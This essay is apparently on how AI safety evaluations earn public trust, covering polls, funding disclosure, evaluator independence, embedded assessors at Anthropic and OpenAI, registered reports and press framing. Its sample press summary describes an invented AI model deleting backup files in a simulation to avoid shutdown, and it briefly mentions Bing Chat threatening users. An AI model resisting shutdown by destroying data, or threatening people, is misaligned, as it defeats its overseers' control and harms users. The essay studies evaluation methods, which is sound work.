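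Landymore concluded that the public was mostly "buying what AI leaders are saying", but a later poll suggests otherwise. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on September 30, 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival, but 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Together, these figures mean that at least 47% of Americans both feared for human survival and distrusted these leaders, the people best known for warning about it. Evidently, millions of people came to that fear without trusting the companies.

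In the same poll, 86 percent wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if it slowed development. This helps explain why the argument over METR matters, since people who distrust the companies' leaders need someone else to check the companies' safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that in its poll from the same month, most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and the public preferred slowing development to stopping it.

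The differences between these figures and earlier ones may not show the effect of September's events. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, reported that 27% of registered voters in early June thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, and that nearly all of them left AI out of their top two issues. But "likely" is a much stronger word than "a moderate chance", which may explain most of the gap between 27% and 63%. On a question that Quinnipiac had asked before, whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives, opinion had barely moved since March.

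These polls can't show how much a policy aim reduces a demonstration's credibility. They record how many people believed the warnings after exposure to some mixture of Coxon, Amodei, Trump, the Hugging Face reports and years of films about robots. The share who saw a moderate risk was 63%, but it might have been 70%, or the same, if Amodei had never asked for anything. The poll questions were also about extinction in general, not a particular test or incident. The 26% figure covers people who suspected a marketing stunt, so it leaves out anyone who thought the companies were sincere about the danger but wanted a convenient law.

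Researchers could answer the question with an experiment like the Dr Wilson ones, telling only half the readers that the investigators of the Hugging Face attack wanted new rules. With 2,000 readers, the experiment would have about an 80% chance of detecting a six-percentage-point difference in belief.

The polls can't measure the effect of Trump's post either. In Politico's survey, 60% of people who had voted for him in 2024 saw at least a moderate risk, compared with 70% of those who had voted for Kamala Harris. But Politico published its results only two days after he called the danger a hoax, so many of his voters may have answered before he said it and weren't necessarily rejecting his view.

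## Norms meant to preserve trust, and whether they work

METR had adopted several of the usual safeguards before critics attacked it in September 2026. It refused money from AI companies and disclosed its staff's ties to them. The critics used some of those disclosures against it. Medicine, psychology and climate science have relied on similar norms for longer, and researchers have tested some of them. The results mostly suggest that these norms do more to make findings accurate than to make people believe them.

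### Disclosing who pays

A reader who knows that a drug company paid for a trial can allow for reporting bias they would otherwise miss. In *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012), Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues tested how doctors make that allowance. They sent summaries of invented drug trials to 503 American internists, and 269 replied. The summaries varied in the rigor of the trial and in whether they listed the funder as a drug company, listed it as the National Institutes of Health, or did not mention funding.

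The doctors could tell good trials from bad ones, but they also rated company-funded trials lower, whether the trial was rigorous or sloppy. The odds that they would be willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high after a company-funded trial as after a government-funded one. If 50% were willing to prescribe the drug after a government-funded trial, about 34% would be willing after a company-funded one.

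Distrust based on a researcher's motive may be partly justified, although motive should matter less once readers can see the methods. Andreas Lundh and colleagues reviewed studies of industry sponsorship in 2017 and found that company-funded drug and device studies reported favourable results about 27% more often than others. Standard checks for bias did not explain the gap. A company can choose a weak rival drug to compare with its own and then run the trial flawlessly, and a rating of the trial's rigour won't reflect that choice. Similarly, an AI tester can choose a scenario that makes the model look bad and then run it flawlessly.

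Disclosure doesn't always change readers' judgments. Leslie John and colleagues (2019) ran a trial at a medical journal in which some peer reviewers saw the authors' conflict-of-interest disclosures and others did not. The disclosures made no measurable difference to reviewers' ratings of the manuscripts.

Disclosing a conflict of interest can also make advice more biased. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people guess the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. They received suggestions from advisers who had examined the jar closely. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, and others earned more when it was high. Those paid for accuracy suggested about $16.50 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when their incentive was secret and $24 when they had to disclose it.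 The guessers discounted the disclosed advice, but not enough to offset the increase, so their average guess was about $18 with disclosure and $17 without it.

Cain and colleagues suggested that advisers who disclose a conflict of interest may exaggerate because they expect listeners to discount their advice, and because they feel freer to exaggerate once they have given a warning. A safety researcher who has openly endorsed a bill could do the same, although nobody seems to have tested this. In a later experiment, Sunita Sah and Loewenstein (2014) let advisers choose whether to accept a conflict, and those who would have to disclose it were more likely to decline. Disclosure therefore seems to work best when advisers can still avoid the conflict.

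People on every side of the AI debate have reason to disclose their financial ties. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) argued that costly AI rules should have to meet a high standard of evidence. Casper and colleagues point out that five of its seventeen authors had for-profit ties that the article did not list. The five included a vice president at Meta and co-founders of AI firms. A note added later says that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but not what those were. The argument could be right regardless of who made it, but a policymaker would have wanted to know about these ties.

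### Who counts as independent

Independence rules try to remove conflicts of interest rather than just disclose them. METR requires staff to write down each potential conflict in full, along with what the person contributed to the assessment, and to judge whether a reasonable outsider would lose trust. This test is demanding because it covers how a conflict looks as well as whether it changed anything. But METR's staff have to guess how the outsider would react, and they are used to a small field where such ties are normal. They could check their guess by showing the disclosure to a few hundred people outside the field.

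METR also refuses donations made by employees of frontier labs or at their direction. That rule is expensive for a nonprofit because many of the people who care most about its work and can afford to support it have worked at those labs.

In December 2025, the AI Evaluator Forum published AEF-1, an attempt at a common standard for the whole field. Transluce, a nonprofit that tests AI models, founded and chairs the Forum, and its *Governance* page describes AEF-1 as a standard and checklist. Under AEF-1, a company must not control the evaluator testing its system, financially or organisationally. Evaluators must disclose potential conflicts, including any stake that the company's competitors hold in them, and say whether anyone working on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor.

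In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, published in early December, Bak-Coleman (2026) called the 19-page AEF-1 "Swiss cheese". Its employment question covers only people who work for the evaluator and the company simultaneously, so it misses someone who left the company last month or is waiting for a job offer from it. *PNAS* asks about the previous 48 months. AEF-1 also doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator. Bak-Coleman adds that it is too lenient about family and friends, does not require disclosure of donors' stakes in AI companies, and cannot stop evaluators from going easy on a company in the hope of being invited back.

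The gap in the employment question has already mattered. One person who worked on METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job there, and METR could still truthfully answer "No" on the checklist. Bak-Coleman learned of this from METR's own report, so METR had disclosed more than the standard required. Bak-Coleman illustrates the gap about competitors with Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire became an assessor for OpenAI in November 2026. AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose Anthropic's stake if Anthropic still holds it, but would not bar Goodfire from assessing OpenAI.

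The Forum does not seem to have replied in the two days after the post. It could fairly say that AEF-1 sets only *minimum* conditions, and it admitted in its September letter that "far more work will be necessary". But a short question about the past four years and any pending job offers would close the most obvious gap with almost no effort. Even a better checklist would depend on what evaluators publish. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), which applied AEF-1 to real evaluations, warned that "not documented" could mean only that a report had left something out.

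The best evidence that independence changes findings comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, which had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan (2013) changed the system for a random group of factories. They assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accuracy. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

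Embedded evaluators at AI companies meet some of these conditions. METR and Transluce take no fee from the companies they assess, but each company still chooses its evaluators, and nobody routinely repeats their work. The experiment changed all these conditions at once, so it can't show which mattered most. It suggests that refusing payment may not be enough while the company chooses its evaluators.

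### What the companies let evaluators publish

Outside access, unlike disclosure, addresses the suspicion that a company has published only the evidence that suits it. The embargo on Séralini's maize study did the opposite by keeping other scientists from seeing the paper. In September the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asked companies to give embedded evaluators the same access as their own highly privileged employees. It also said companies should redact reports only temporarily and only to protect a few interests, such as security and intellectual property.

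Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has fully met those conditions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced employee-like access for METR. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) emphasised that the company could not veto what METR published, but EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) noted that it could still require redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed on November 16, announcing four assessors, each with a narrower task than METR's. Two of them, Apollo Research and Transluce, have published their terms in some detail.

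| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Six people | Six people for four months | Six-week pilot |
| Publication | METR publishes its results | Two public reports | One report, under Transluce's editorial control |
| Can the company stop or delay it? | No veto | OpenAI may request a delay | OpenAI may request a delay |
| Redaction | Non-public information | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
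| Extra limits | None as strict as those at OpenAI | Nothing from staff conversations unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently | No published results on internal-only models |
| May say that redactions affected its conclusions | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to "employee-level" access. The pilot also bans publishing results about internal-only models, which is a serious limit because the newest and most capable models are usually internal first. An independent committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full results, so someone outside management will see those findings even if the public does not.

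The right to describe redactions has already proved useful. In its November assessment of Anthropic, METR listed which important evidence it could and could not discuss. This let readers see how much Anthropic had removed, which is hard to reconcile with a promise to keep redactions narrow.

METR's access also allowed a comparison of Anthropic's public and private statements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version of the report put the figure just below two and said it could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and thought "roughly two" would have told readers more. The public statement was not false, but it sounded more reassuring than the private one, and only someone who could read both would have noticed.

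OpenAI's programme drew criticism within weeks. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards yet existed for such work, that it expected to deepen the relationships, and that assessors could ask to speak to more people. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, then said OpenAI was treating the whole assignment as "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026).

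*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) had already recommended agreeing on access rights before a review begins, so that a developer can't narrow them after an evaluator finds something worrying. The public statements don't make clear whether OpenAI narrowed the scope or the two sides had understood the same words differently. Apollo accepted terms that it said fell short of its own standard for a credible evaluation, presumably because partial access seemed better than none. If its final report finds no sign of sabotage, that finding will apply only to the parts of the training it could examine.

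Giving evaluators access also burdens the companies. Each additional person who can see a model's training methods might leak them, and evaluators take up the time of the engineers who know the system best. No experiment seems to have tested whether such access increases public trust in a company's safety claims.

### Fixing the protocol first

Judging by the numbers in the opening section, most of a justified discount seems to come from selective reporting and search effort. Researchers in several sciences have tried to control both through *registered reports*. A journal reviews the question and methods before the researchers collect data, and promises to publish the paper whatever they find. Running more analyses until one works then doesn't improve the researchers' chances of publication, and the journal can't reject the paper because the result is dull.

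Registered reports change what gets published. Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens (2021) compared 152 ordinary psychology papers with 71 registered reports. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but in only 44% of the registered reports. The 96% is too high to be a complete record, because even if every hypothesis were true and every study had an 80% chance of detecting the effect, only about 80% would be supported. Some of the gap may come from researchers choosing registered reports for replications or for hypotheses they thought unlikely, so registration may explain less than the full 52 points.

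Medicine saw a similar change after researchers began registering each trial's main outcome in advance. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) examined large heart disease trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. They found that 17 of 30 trials published before 2000 showed a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 published later. Other things also changed, including the quality of ordinary treatment, but a drop from 57% to 8% is hard to explain without some selective reporting in the earlier trials.

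There is less evidence that registration makes people trust a result. Sarahanne Field and colleagues tested this on researchers in a 2020 registered report, and the results were inconclusive. Registration may still help against opponents who look for a procedural fault. Judge Osteen ruled that the EPA had committed itself to a conclusion on passive smoking before doing the research. A public protocol that fixed the agency's choice of studies and confidence interval beforehand would have been a strong answer.

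AI testers can't simply copy the format. A journal may take months to review a protocol, by which time the model may be out of date. Testers who try only the scenarios they listed in advance will also miss failures that nobody had thought of yet. One solution is to search freely, count every version tried, and then run the chosen scenario again several times without changing it. The count indicates how hard the behaviour was to find, and the new runs show how reliably it occurs in that scenario. Testers should also choose some ordinary tasks in advance and report those results even if nothing happens.

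Another problem with publishing a scenario early is that it may end up in a model's training data. A tester could instead publish a cryptographic hash of the protocol, as Anthropic did with the software flaws it could not yet describe, and reveal the text afterwards. But a tester could also publish hashes of fifty protocols in obscure places and reveal only the one that worked, so an outside body would need to keep a single register of all the hashes.

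Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome of their laboratory trial of AI and novices in advance, and published a result that gave little support for alarm. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a standard for what companies should report about tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities, including how they ran the tests and how the results affected decisions. Reporting standards take less effort than registration, but a company that lists its methods after seeing the results can still choose which tests to describe.

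### Findings without prescriptions

The IPCC is required to separate its findings from recommendations. Under its principles, reports should be "neutral with respect to policy", which it usually explains as being relevant to policy without prescribing it. In practice, this means writing conditional statements. In 2018, for example, the IPCC reported that keeping warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot would require cutting carbon dioxide emissions by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030, but it did not say that governments should make those cuts. Readers who think the cuts would cost too much can therefore accept the finding without supporting the goal.

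The IPCC's rule against recommending policies counters the suspicion that researchers bent the facts to fit a law, and it gives people who dislike the law less reason to deny the problem. It is hard to tell how well the rule works, because there is no similar body that makes recommendations to compare the IPCC with, and critics have still accused the IPCC of being political for decades. In the experiments with Dr Wilson and the Dutch garden professor, recommending an ordinary climate policy reduced credibility little or not at all, which suggests that staying neutral on such policies gains little. The gain might be larger where a policy is unpopular or associated with one party.

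Trying to stay neutral can also lead people to leave out facts. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line. In 2014 they cut figures showing emissions by groups of countries from one summary, partly because the groupings could affect negotiations over who should pay. The material stayed in the full report, which far fewer people read.

Casper and colleagues raise the deeper objection that the available evidence about AI is already slanted, so a policy that waits for neutral evidence will inherit the slant. Companies decide which incidents to disclose. Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong after its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Some harms are also easier to measure than others. Researchers can count openly racist answers, for example, but subtler associations persist after training removes those answers. An unprecedented disaster leaves no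 evidence until it happens. The space shuttle *Challenger* completed nine flights before it broke apart in 1986, a record statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

Casper and colleagues also think that demands for more evidence can be a way to stall. They print three unattributed passages asking for stronger proof before acting, which are hard to tell apart. One comes from a doctor testifying about tobacco in 1965, one from a 1990 paper against climate action and one from the 2024 letter against California's SB 1047. The similarity shows that people can use such language to delay action, but not that they are doing so in any particular case. A request for stronger proof that was unjustified for tobacco in 1965 can be justified for a chatbot study with no control group. They also warn against treating everyone who asks for evidence as part of one camp.

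The most useful distinction Casper and colleagues draw is between rules that restrict what companies may build and rules that make them gather and share information. It is reasonable to demand strong evidence before passing the first kind, which can be costly and hard to reverse, but circular to demand it before passing the second, which would produce the missing evidence. A team can still separate findings from recommendations by publishing a result on one page and arguing on another for acting before the evidence is complete. Casper and colleagues object to using neutrality as a reason to wait, since waiting is itself a policy position.

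### What a six-week delay signals

A researcher can also support a warning by giving something up. Gordon Kraft-Todd and colleagues (2018) studied a campaign in 58 Connecticut towns in which volunteers encouraged their neighbours to install solar panels. Volunteers who had installed panels through the programme recruited about 63% more households than those who had not. The study did not assign volunteers at random, so the more committed volunteers may also have been more persuasive, but the team's survey experiments produced results in the same direction.

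Anthropic announced its most recent sacrifice on November 30, 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei said the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research, and had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. Amodei said no incident had prompted the delay.

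The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the delay. Anthropic's smaller-scale research and its competitors' work continue in the meantime.

The estimate is a good reason to think the delay did little for safety. Its value as a signal of sincerity depends instead on how much the company gave up. Suppose a reader thinks it 50% likely that Anthropic's leaders believe their own warnings, and that leaders who believe them would order such a delay half the time. If sceptical leaders would order it a quarter of the time for the publicity, the delay raises that 50% to 67%. If it meant giving up so much that sceptics would order it only 5% of the time, the figure would rise to 91%.

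Outsiders can't easily tell which case is closer. If the delay barely slows the company's progress, it may have done little to weaken its position against other labs. The pause on releases could hurt the company far more, because customers pay for released models, but Anthropic itself judges the filters that determine how long the pause lasts. The signal would be easier to assess if Anthropic published how much revenue it expects to lose and the conditions for ending the pause. Even a very expensive delay would not show that Anthropic's leaders are right. Evaluators have to settle that with evidence about the models.

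### A press summary, rewritten

Several of these norms fit into a few sentences. Suppose an invented nonprofit, the Harbour Institute, sends journalists this summary:

> **AI sabotages company to avoid being switched off**
>
> Researchers revealed today that a leading AI model destroyed a company's backup files in 90% of tests after learning it would be shut down. The findings show why Congress must pass the AI Licensing Act now.

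Every number in it could be accurate, but a reader would come away thinking that a real company had lost its files and that the model usually behaves this way. A better version might read:

> **AI deletes files to avoid shutdown in a simulated company**
>
> An AI model deleted backup files in 45 of 50 runs of a simulation in which doing so would prevent its shutdown. The researchers had told it to finish its work "whatever happens".
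>
> They tried 60 versions of the scenario, and the model deleted files in 7 of them. For this report, they ran the version that produced the behaviour most often 50 more times. In 500 runs of ordinary office tasks, which they had selected beforehand, the model never deleted files to avoid shutdown. The institute has published all 60 scenarios and the logs.
>
> *Funding:* A foundation whose main donor owns shares in a rival AI company paid for the study. The model's developer gave free access and did not see the results before publication.
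>
> *Policy view (separate from these results):* The institute has supported the AI Licensing Act since March, before it began this study. The study does not test whether licensing would prevent such behaviour.

The 45 runs are good evidence that the model can behave this way, and because they were fresh runs, the long search does not explain them. The 7 versions out of 60 show how much searching it took to find the behaviour. The 500 uneventful runs suggest that the rate in tasks like those is below about 0.6%, at 95% confidence. A sceptic can doubt the institute's choice of scenario or object to its donor, but does not have to guess what either was.

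The rewritten version is over three times as long, and many editors would cut everything after the first paragraph, so the words "simulated company" belong in the headline and the instruction to finish "whatever happens" belongs near the top. The institute would probably get less coverage, which is a real drawback if the danger is serious. But an opponent would find it harder to discredit the study later by revealing the 60 versions or the donor, because journalists would already know about both.

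### When silence about policy misleads

Leaving out the last paragraph and reporting only the results, as some researchers prefer, may not make a study look neutral. Vraga and colleagues found that readers sometimes infer a scientist's politics from the choice of risk alone. The omission can also make a policy aim more damaging when it comes out. If a journalist later finds the tester's name on a draft bill, the study will look as though it had a hidden purpose from the start.

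When testers don't disclose their position on regulation, neutral testers lose credibility too, because readers can't tell them from advocates who kept searching for an alarming result. If advocates reliably declared their position, readers could treat silence as some evidence of neutrality and would discount neutral testers less. But declaring mostly hurts the advocate and helps neutral testers, so advocates are unlikely to do it consistently unless journals, funders or evaluators' associations require it.

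The IPCC can stay silent about what governments should do because its rule is public and applies to every report. A company that lobbies on AI bills has no such rule, so it would do better to keep one public page listing the bills it supports or opposes, with dates, and link to it from every safety report. Cain and colleagues' coin experiment is a reason not to rely on disclosure alone, since people who have admitted a bias may feel free to act on it. Declaring a policy view is safest when the tester has also fixed the test protocol in advance, which leaves less room to exaggerate.
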